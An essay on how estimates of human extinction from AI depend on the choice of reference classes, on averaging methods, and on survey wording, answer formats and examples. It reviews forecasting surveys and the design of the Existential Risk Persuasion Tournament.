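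**Dangerous new technologies.** AI plainly belongs in this class. No invention has caused human extinction, so the base rate is zero, but nobody would conclude that the risk is exactly zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption for an unknown probability, called the Jeffreys prior, whose average is 50%. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate becomes

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

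His 5% estimate corresponds to nine broad kinds of threatening invention (*n* = 9). Counting individual inventions over the same history raises *n* to about 81 and lowers the estimate to 0.6%.

The choice of prior matters at least as much. Another common prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 9% for nine inventions. A prior with a mean of 1% and the same strength as the Jeffreys prior would give 0.1%. Freitas-Groff says his figures for this class should perhaps be treated as an upper bound, because they ignore everything else known about extinction, including how long humans have survived.

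**Past predictions of doom.** Freitas-Groff has no separate class for these, but sceptics often point out that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it hasn't come. Putting 200 failed predictions into the formula above gives about 1 in 400. Adding 1,800 more, however implausible they were, would lower that to about 1 in 4,000. An estimate of AI risk shouldn't fall tenfold because someone found more failed predictions.

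The class of failed apocalyptic prophecies reflects a real human tendency toward apocalyptic thinking, but it leaves out the content of the predictions. When physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself. The failure of earlier prophecies did not help them answer that question. Also, if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any living critic would find that all such predictions had failed.

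**Large economic transformations.** Farming and the Industrial Revolution changed how nearly everyone lived. Freitas-Groff estimates a 1.25% to 17.8% chance that a major invention has an effect on that scale within fifty years, with an arithmetic mean of 13.67%. This class captures the breadth of AI's possible effects better than the others, but it concerns a different outcome from human extinction. Neither transformation came close to causing extinction, and the world's population grew enormously after both.

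Freitas-Groff uses it and the shares of resources that humans, governments and companies control to estimate how much of humanity's present resources AI might come to control. His averages range from 16% to 26%, far above his averages for extinction. Control by AI isn't necessarily bad if people decide what the AI does, so these aren't estimates of harm. They matter to anyone using Ord's category of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control. Freitas-Groff thinks the risk of that is between his figures for extinction and for takeover.

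He acknowledges that the two remaining classes in the table are weaker. Few reported AI incidents had killed anyone, and none of the curves he fitted to the deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test. Some curves gave an annual chance of eight billion deaths of zero, and one gave about 1 in 10,000. (The table's maximum of 0.139% is higher because it is really the ten-year figure.) For products, it is hard to decide what counts as a comparable failure. More than half of American car models were recalled for safety problems within fifty years, but a faulty part almost never kills the car's owner, let alone everyone else.

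### How weights and averages change the answer

Combining all his reference classes, Freitas-Groff gets an arithmetic mean of 3.75% and a geometric mean of 0.032% for the first fifty years. The arithmetic mean is more than 100 times the geometric mean, even though both use the same data and weights.

The reason is easier to see with only two classes, so the table below combines the arithmetic means for newly capable species (6.69%) and known extinction threats (0.00539%).

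| Weight on the species class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 0.67% | 0.011% |

The arithmetic mean stays high as long as the species class gets more than negligible weight, because the other figure is too small to affect it. The geometric mean gives tiny numbers much more influence, sometimes absurdly so. Freitas-Groff's list of known threats includes a 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ annual chance that the vacuum of space will collapse. With equal weights, that entry would lower the geometric mean of all sixteen threats to about 10⁻⁴⁸. He avoids this by replacing zeros, and apparently this entry too, with the next smallest value.

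The right average depends on what the weights mean. If a weight is the probability that a class is the right guide to AI, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. A 50% chance that the risk is 6.69% contributes more than 3 percentage points on its own, however small the risk is otherwise. The model-error formula works the same way. The geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a noisy estimate of the same quantity and the errors span orders of magnitude in both directions. Species and asteroids don't look like two noisy estimates of one quantity, so the arithmetic mean seems the better choice here, but it makes the result depend almost entirely on a weight that someone chose by judgement. Freitas-Groff's published averages imply that he gave the species class a little over half of the total weight, and that class supplies about 95% of his 3.75% average.

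His overall averages depend on the period too, falling to 1.04% and 0.007% for the first ten years. For known extinction threats, he also calculates the risk per event, such as one biological attack, instead of per year. The arithmetic mean is then 0.122%, about 23 times the fifty-year figure. The risk per event is the better measure for anyone who thinks the danger from AI will come mainly when the first superhuman systems arrive.

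The ten-year averages aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade, which is ten times the higher average, because Hubinger's decade started in September 2026, while Freitas-Groff's starts when superhuman AI exists. Freitas-Groff blurs this distinction when he describes his fifty-year results as the risk by 2070, which would be correct only if superhuman AI had existed by about 2020.

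The work is rough, as he says. He gives the fifty-year mean for the species class as 6.69% in his summary but 8.24% in the section that explains it. Errors of that size matter little compared with the choice of classes, though. His own range for extinction runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and he offers it as a starting point for further argument. The exercise is useful for working out what someone must believe to reach a given estimate. Someone who puts extinction at 5% is probably relying on the species class or on past inventions, while someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 must think both nearly irrelevant.

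### Missing data and missing theory

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the same candidates and reject the whole exercise of choosing one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory of how the thing works, and subjective estimation based on the forecaster's judgement.

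Induction works well when the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" places events along a spectrum. Coin tosses are at the reliable end. Car accidents come next, where choosing different past drivers might shift the estimate by 20%, an error insurers can tolerate. Probabilities for political events, such as a country leaving the eurozone, are much harder to estimate, and the probability of extinction by AI is harder still. The essay argues that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are not evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

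Narayanan and Kapoor take their example of deduction from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes says his chance of catching a suspect that night is exactly two-thirds. He can be precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts in turn for a hidden jewel. Asteroids allow similar deductions. Physics connects an object's size to the energy of its impact, and researchers can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Estimates of asteroid risk can therefore draw on both past data and a theory. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither, because the risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a good forecasting record elsewhere wouldn't help, since nobody can check a forecaster's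 skill on events this rare.

Their conclusion about policy also depends on their political premise that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stopped companies from releasing open AI models would burden them and owe them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't count as one. They don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts.

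The rate of asteroid impacts is measured, but the chance that an impact would kill everyone is a judgement, as estimates of AI risk are. The contrast between asteroids and AI is therefore weaker for extinction than for impacts. Still, the extinction risk from asteroids can't be higher than the measured impact rate, and no comparable measurement puts an upper limit on the risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also judge some of the reference classes on a question that Freitas-Groff didn't use them to answer. His figures assume that superhuman AI exists, so the species class doesn't need to be evidence of whether anyone will build it. Their objection about losing control is harder to answer, because animals never controlled humans in the first place.

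### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Some critics reply that no event has a perfect reference class, so AI differs from car accidents only in degree. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. Still, the thousandfold gap between Freitas-Groff's reference classes suggests that the difference is large enough to matter.

Others, including the blogger Scott Alexander, defend probabilities for events that happen only once. His examples in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* include a landing on Mars before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI. He is right that such events can be given probabilities, but some probabilities should be held more firmly than others. Someone who knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, should put heads at 50%, just as they would for a fair coin. Ten heads in a row should then raise the estimate a lot for the bent coin and hardly at all for the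 fair one. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about unique events. But they argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI, because there is too little evidence behind them and reasonable opinions vary too widely.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them more directly in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She points out that governments already have to think about risks without clear reference classes, such as nuclear escalation. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because newspapers published confident and contradictory articles in the weeks before it about whether Russia would attack. The combined forecast on Metaculus was more useful to readers than those articles. It was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

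The example shows that forecasters can do useful work without a good base rate. But it is a single success, and the forecasters had satellite images and troop movements to react to, on a question that would be settled within months. Hickman thinks AI is similar because new benchmarks and laws keep arriving. These are relevant to how fast AI is advancing, but it is much less clear how far they should move an estimate of extinction risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor find no basis for that step.

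Her argument is stronger when she applies Narayanan and Kapoor's standard to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. She asks by how much. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would raise it. Unreliable estimates could as easily be too low as too high. They list reasons to expect overestimates, such as the tendency of worried people to join the field, but decline to weigh the reasons for underestimates because they think only those who want restrictions have to justify a number. That view about the burden of proof gives no reason to think the risk is small.

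*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to call for urgent research and precautions. This is a weaker condition than a 1% chance of extinction, because humanity might survive the technology. The argument still requires a rough probability estimate, and it leaves open which precautions are worth taking. Gowers took a modest version of this attitude in 2026, when he joined the advisory panel of the AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be about AI. He had previously worried more about climate change.

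The dispute revived in September 2026 after Hubinger's post. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objected that the public takes a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert finding. He wrote that epidemiologists in the COVID debates had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, and that nothing comparable exists for AI extinction. He accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants researchers to warn the public without giving a probability.

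Gold's contrast is sound, although even epidemiologists had a reference class problem. SARS, caused by a close relative of the COVID virus, had killed nearly 10% of known patients and then disappeared. The 2009 flu had spread everywhere and killed a far smaller share. But epidemiologists had a steady supply of new cases, which AI researchers lack, and those cases soon showed how COVID differed from both. Gold's remedy is also vague, because when he calls the risks from AI "serious", a reader can't tell whether he means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Hickman had made the same complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's word "negligible". Giving the number along with its basis seems better than withholding it. An estimate worded as "over 10%, by my own judgement, with no data behind it" would have met most of Gold's objection.

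### Loose appeals to the "outside view"

People on both sides of these arguments often claim to be taking the outside view, a term from psychology. Someone planning a project takes the inside view if they estimate how long it will take by thinking through the steps, and the outside view if they look at how long similar projects took. Freitas-Groff quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill.

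In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that the term has come to cover almost anything. He had earlier encouraged people to use the outside view more, but then noticed them, and himself, applying the name to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. By his estimate, only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The other methods gained authority from evidence about reference classes, although that evidence did not cover them. Someone who says "on the outside view, AI doom is unlikely" may therefore be relying on a dataset or only on a sense that the idea is weird.

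He wants people to name the method they are using, and he distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases that are less alike. By that standard, most of the candidates for AI are analogies. The displacement of species by humans is one striking case, and there have been two or three great economic transformations. Known extinction threats are more numerous, but asteroids and bioweapons have little in common beyond the outcome people fear. These comparisons may still be useful, but studies of people predicting how late a project will finish are no reason to trust a probability taken from these comparisons.

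Freitas-Groff anticipates a related objection, that two people will keep answering each other with rival reference classes. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of answers is still informative. That seems right, provided nobody presents one class as *the* outside view to end the discussion.

### A procedure for choosing

Choosing reference classes after seeing their base rates makes it easy to bias the estimate, even by accident. So it is best to write down the classes, their weights and the counting rules before looking at any results. The counting rules determine, for example, whether chemical weapons are one invention or many, and for past inventions the choice of rule alone changed the answer eightfold. Someone who already knows the figures can ask another person to set the weights.

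Each class then needs a sentence explaining what process produced the outcome in the past and why AI would set off the same process. For displaced species, the process might be that a more capable competitor took the resources they needed. For asteroids, it would be that dust blocked the sun and people starved, which has nothing to do with how AI might fail. If we can't honestly explain why AI would set off the same process, the class may still be useful as a point of comparison, but it shouldn't influence the estimate.

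The result should be a range that shows which reference class produced each end. "Between 0.005% and 7% over fifty years, depending on whether AI is more like known threats or like a new species" is more useful than a single figure of 3.75%, because a reader can see what the disagreement is about. A report can also add an average if it states the weights and the type of mean.

Some parts of the question have better evidence than the whole, so it helps to split it:

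*P*(extinction) = *P*(superhuman AI) × *P*(loss of control, given superhuman AI) × *P*(extinction, given loss of control)

This formula covers only extinction through loss of control, so deliberate misuse would need a separate calculation. Forecasters have a track record on technical milestones, and even Narayanan and Kapoor think those forecasts are worth making, though they warn that vague definitions can make them less useful. The comparison with asteroids and other known threats belongs in the last factor, as evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 80%, 5% to 50%, and 1% to 50%. Their product ranges from 0.04% to 20%. Raising the 80% to 90% would barely change that range, so better timelines would do little to narrow it.

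Finally, it is worth recording in advance what evidence would change the estimate, and checking that the numbers fit together. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts AI extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a major cyberattack that uses AI and shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, she suggests, the sceptic might move to one in a thousand. But the original estimate has to include the worlds in which the attack happens, so

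*P*(extinction, given the attack) ≤ *P*(extinction) / *P*(attack) = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

A sceptic who would really raise their estimate to one in a thousand should already put the risk at one in 100,000 or higher. Working this out in advance can show people that they are more worried than they thought, or that they would change their minds less than they claim.

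## How examples and answer scales change the estimate

Checking whether someone's estimates are consistent with each other is useful only if those estimates are fairly stable. Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on elicitation, meaning how the question is asked, including the wording, the answer scale and any examples. In one survey, changing the procedure lowered the median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction by a factor of 600,000. By comparison, switching between reference classes for AI changes the estimate by only a factor of about 1,000.

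### How a starting number pulls an estimate

Anchoring bias is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number or example seen beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The number obviously had nothing to do with Africa, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce its effect.

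Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have and adjust it, but stop too early. The starting number can also come from a person's own calculation. They gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. For students who saw the same numbers in the order 1 to 8, the median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

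Estimates of complicated risks are open to the same error. If a machine has 50 essential parts and each has a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%, but someone who starts from 1% will probably guess too low. Tversky and Kahneman gave nuclear reactors as an example. If a plan needs seven independent steps to succeed and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is about 48%, but someone who starts from 90% will probably guess too high. Anchoring could therefore make people overestimate AI risk if they picture a long chain of events that must all happen, and underestimate it if they picture many separate ways for things to go wrong.

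Equivalent questions can also produce different probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. For each quantity, one group chose a value so extreme that they saw only a 10% chance of the truth lying beyond it. A second group saw the median answers and gave the odds that the truth lay beyond them. Odds of 9 to 1 against would have matched the first group's 10%, but the second group's median answer was 3 to 1, or a 25% chance. The truth lay beyond the values 24% of the time, so the question about odds gave more accurate probabilities in this case.

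Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, gave people a true and relevant starting number and asked them to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Some participants learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and others learned that electrocution killed 1,000. The motor vehicle group gave higher estimates for most of the other causes, by a factor of up to about five, but both groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order.

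People in these experiments also overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Asteroid impacts are both rare and dramatic, so listeners may overestimate that danger too. If they do, "about as likely as an asteroid impact" will sound more alarming than the speaker intended.

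### The percentage and "1 in X" survey

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger shift when it surveyed the public as part of its 2022 tournament project. It asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both fell between the medians of the tournament's experts and those of its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

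The institute later surveyed the same sample again, using a different procedure. It first gave people ten examples of events with known or calculable probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage, without examples | Median as "1 in X", after ten examples | Size of the fall |
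|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

Some retellings swap the figures in the third column, giving 1 in 30 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 15 million for extinction by AI. That can't be right, because the risk of extinction from any cause includes the risk from AI.

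A drop of nearly six orders of magnitude greatly changes any calculation that uses the estimate. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. As in the experiment on causes of death, the sizes of the estimates changed much more than their relation to each other. AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes under the original procedure and 50% under the new one. These are ratios of group medians, so individuals may have changed their answers in other ways.

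Treating the lower numbers as what people believed all along would be a mistake. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone is about 1 in a million per century, or 15 times the graduates' median of 1 in 15 million for all causes combined. His figure covers a slightly longer period and a broader outcome, and Salotti's much lower asteroid estimates would fit under the graduates' median. But that median also has to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, and defending it would require extraordinary confidence about all three.

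The percentages are also suspect. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the survey in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI. When the journalist asked whether that meant she saw no chance of AI causing human extinction, she put the chance at maybe 15%. Few people would call themselves optimistic about a flight that had a 15% chance of killing them. Khan may have meant only that extinction was less likely than not, and picked a number that sounded small.

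The institute also tried a set of examples without the lowest probabilities. Several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say "very unlikely" in whatever terms the researcher provides. In both cases their number depends on where the researcher ended the list, so using it in a calculation would be risky.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning these days and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez could compare how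 often each kind of accident happens. She would have had much less basis for comparison if he had asked about extinction by AI. Even for stings, Karger said he didn't know whether examples help on average.

This affects how people should use asteroids in arguments about AI. Someone who hears about a one-in-a-million chance of an asteroid impact before forming an opinion on AI may give a lower estimate of AI risk, even if they would agree that asteroid impacts are not evidence about AI. Hearing that nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing could raise their estimate. In both cases, a comparison meant only to convey the size of a risk or to set a standard would change the estimate itself.

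### Separating the format from the examples

The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from each. People were also answering for a second time, which may have led some to reconsider.

The examples may well have lowered the estimates, since several described very rare events and some people copied the lowest one. The answer format may also matter. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events that could easily go either way, such as elections. To that reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate of extinction risk and 1 in 1,000 felt like a high one, although they are the same probability.

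Research on risk communication partly supports this. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone expressing a given level of worry might therefore choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format, and the survey answers shifted in that direction. But that research concerns how people react to numbers they read, while the graduates had to produce their own.

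Evidence from weather forecasting gives less support to the format explanation. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which switching between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than whether the number matched the decision. People deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when they knew the chance of winds above 20 knots, but far more when they knew the chance of winds below it, although either number gives the other by subtraction. In another experiment, people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. These results give little reason to expect format alone to change an estimate by six orders of magnitude, but neither involves probabilities as small as one in a million.

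A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four groups and ask them only once. The institute's survey gives rough values for two of the four combinations.

| Answer format | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | unknown |
| "1 in X" | unknown | 1 in 15 million |

Suppose, for illustration, that a new experiment gave the same two answers again, and that the two missing answers were 1 in 200 for "1 in X" without examples and 1 in 200,000 for percentages with examples. The format alone would then have lowered the estimate 10-fold and the examples alone 10,000-fold. If these effects multiplied, together they would lower it 100,000-fold. The actual fall would be 750,000-fold, so the remaining factor of 7.5 would come from the format and the examples reinforcing each other.

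One commenter proposed a further test of whether the content of the examples matters. People would see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime), still in the "1 in X" format. If estimates stayed near 5%, the rare examples probably caused the fall. If estimates still dropped to one in several million, the format would be the better explanation. The test would explain the shift, but it wouldn't show which answer was closer to the truth.

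It is less clear whether the same thing would happen to the experts and superforecasters whose estimates get quoted. In the same discussion, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect in the tournament because many experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If the new procedure lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 instead of a million, their median of 3% for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 330,000.

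The experts may have had anchors of their own. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it. Readers can't tell from the final numbers alone whether an expert who read the earlier estimates and answered near 5% was anchored by them or convinced by the arguments behind them.

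In 2024 Karger said the institute hadn't yet tried the "1 in X" procedure on superforecasters or experts. He also described a large experiment on eliciting low probabilities, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, in which some methods seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others. The experiment had data from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can forecast rare or unprecedented events. No published experiment appears to settle how much an expert's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI depends on the format and the examples.

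### Surveys that ask for words or rankings

Pollsters can avoid numbers by asking whether something is "likely", or which danger is the greatest. These questions are easier for respondents, but they create other problems.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% of Americans thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction, and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. AI ranked above alien invasion and infertility but below asteroid impacts. Nuclear war ranked highest among the specific causes, with about 70% of respondents considering it at least somewhat likely to cause extinction.

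YouGov didn't set a time limit, so the public's ranking isn't necessarily wrong, even though the chance of any impact by an asteroid over 1 km this century is only about 1 in 120,000 on Ord's figures. An asteroid over 10 km hits Earth about every 150 million years, so at least one is almost certain to hit in the next billion years. Someone thinking that far ahead could reasonably rank asteroids above AI and still believe that AI was far more dangerous this century. Most respondents probably weren't thinking about geological time, but we can't tell from the poll what period they had in mind.

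Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested the effect of a deadline with 2,444 Americans in April 2023. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and that 22% thought so for 50 years. YouGov's combined figure, with no deadline, was 44%. The deadline may not explain the whole gap, because YouGov's "somewhat likely" may not mean the same as Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely". The rise from 9% to 22% is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because the same organisation used the same answer options for both periods.

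Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%, and asteroid impact again ranked above AI. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities of extinction, so they can make a small difference in belief look large. If everyone put nuclear war at 11% and AI at 10%, nuclear war would get every vote. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its college graduates for percentages, the medians for nuclear war and AI by 2100 were both 2%. The samples and deadlines differed, but equal medians in that survey are compatible with nuclear war getting about ten times as many votes as AI in the other.

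An open question avoids suggesting answers. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* asked 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counted "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology", and 24% of respondents mentioned AI, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. This is a fair test of how many people think of AI without a prompt, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because someone could list AI third and consider all three events nearly impossible.

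Summarising answers with a single number can also hide how much they vary. In an earlier American survey on extinction by AI before 2100, Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the second. The median is also more than seven times the 2% that the Forecasting Research Institute got from college graduates for the same outcome and deadline.

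The rankings are still useful for choosing a comparison. Many people consider asteroids a more likely cause of extinction than AI, so they could accept LeCun's comparison and still be quite worried about AI. A speaker who means "less than one in a million" should give that number along with the asteroid comparison.

### A procedure for asking

No method has been shown to produce accurate estimates of extinction risk. A careful procedure can still reveal how much an answer depends on the way the question is asked, and it takes only a few extra minutes per person.

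A survey should specify the outcome and the deadline, then ask for a probability before mentioning asteroids, lightning or anyone else's estimate. Respondents should answer in a blank box that accepts decimals. A multiple-choice list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90% makes low answers look normal, and a slider that moves in whole percentage points excludes anything between zero and 1%. If respondents need background reading, they should see the arguments first and earlier forecasts only after they have answered.

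It also helps to ask for the lowest and highest values a person finds plausible before asking for a best guess. A range of 1 in 10 million to 5% would show that the person's best guess shouldn't carry much weight. Conservation biologists use this kind of questioning, and *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* credits their field with important innovations in structured expert elicitation.

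A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests first asking for the order of magnitude, such as whether the chance is above or below 1%, then whether it is above or below 0.1%, and only afterwards narrowing it down. People can do this without knowing anything about lightning. The options should extend well above and below any answer the researcher expects, because some respondents will choose whichever is lowest.

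A scale for extinction risk should give each order of magnitude the same amount of space. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a printed scale for experts that is marked with both numbers and words, since most people are more comfortable with words. This suits moderate probabilities, but on a 10 cm line running evenly from 0 to 100%, one in a million would be a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from zero, which is too close to mark.

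**Examples should cover the whole scale.** Coin tosses are convenient because their probabilities are exact and they have nothing to do with the risk being estimated. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, of twenty about 1 in a million, and of thirty about 1 in a billion. At the upper end, the chance of at least one head is 88% in three tosses and 99% in seven. Each example should have its probability printed beside it, because people tend to overestimate the chance of long runs. The researcher should leave asteroids off the list if they plan to compare the answer with asteroid risk later.

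It helps to ask for the estimate again after the examples and keep both answers, since the second isn't automatically better. If the second is much lower, it's worth asking what changed. The person has corrected a misunderstanding if they say they hadn't realised how large 1% is, but probably hasn't if they picked the last example on the list.

Researchers should ask for both a percentage and a "1 in X" chance, with half the respondents getting the percentage question first. They should then convert one answer into the other format, show respondents any mismatch, and let them revise either answer. For example, someone who wrote 2% and 1 in 30 million would be told that 2% is 1 in 50. Researchers should also keep the original answers, because the size of the mismatch shows how firmly the person holds the estimate.

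**Check the parts against the total.** If a person gives separate probabilities for each cause of extinction, including "anything else", their total must satisfy

largest single part ≤ total ≤ sum of all the parts

Suppose someone gives 2% for AI, 1% for nuclear war, 1% for engineered diseases and 0.1% for everything else. The total has to lie between 2% and 4.1%, so a total of 1% or 10% needs revising. This check works on one person's answers but not on group medians, which may not add up even when every individual is consistent. An estimate of the risk by 2030 also can't exceed an estimate of the same risk by 2050, and extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe.

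Some inconsistencies are easier to notice when the estimates are restated in words. The commenter who suggested starting with orders of magnitude describes a person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics. The researcher can point out that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk and ask whether the person meant that. Many people who worry about engineered diseases would want to change their estimates.

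Researchers should publish the exact wording, the examples and the order of the questions, along with the median and spread of answers for each format. They should also report how many people answered zero, since a zero could mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with". A useful summary might read: "The median was 2% when respondents gave percentages without seeing examples, and 1 in 4,000 when they gave '1 in X' chances after seeing examples. Both times, 70% of respondents ranked AI above asteroids." Readers could then rely on the ranking more than on either number.

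## What forecasters say about different catastrophes

Wording can shift an estimate so much that one person's figure for asteroids and another's for AI may not be comparable. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) reduced this problem in 2022 by asking the same people the same detailed questions about AI, nuclear war and natural hazards. Their median forecasts of the chance of extinction by 2100 were far higher for AI than for natural hazards. But individual forecasters disagreed enormously, even about hazards scientists can measure.

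### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for a grant to run the tournament in 2021, soon after Ord published his table of risks. Ordinary forecasting tournaments ask about events in the next year or two and reward accurate forecasters, but that reward would come too late for people making forecasts for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the format suits existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

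The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament then ran in four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
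2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, experts worked with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to debate each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. They had to explain their reasoning and wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

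For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on how closely they predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% could therefore score well by predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4% and experts 3%. The hope is that people who understand how others reason also have good judgement about the future. In a summary for the institute, Rose Hadshar cites some evidence that good reciprocal scorers are more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones.

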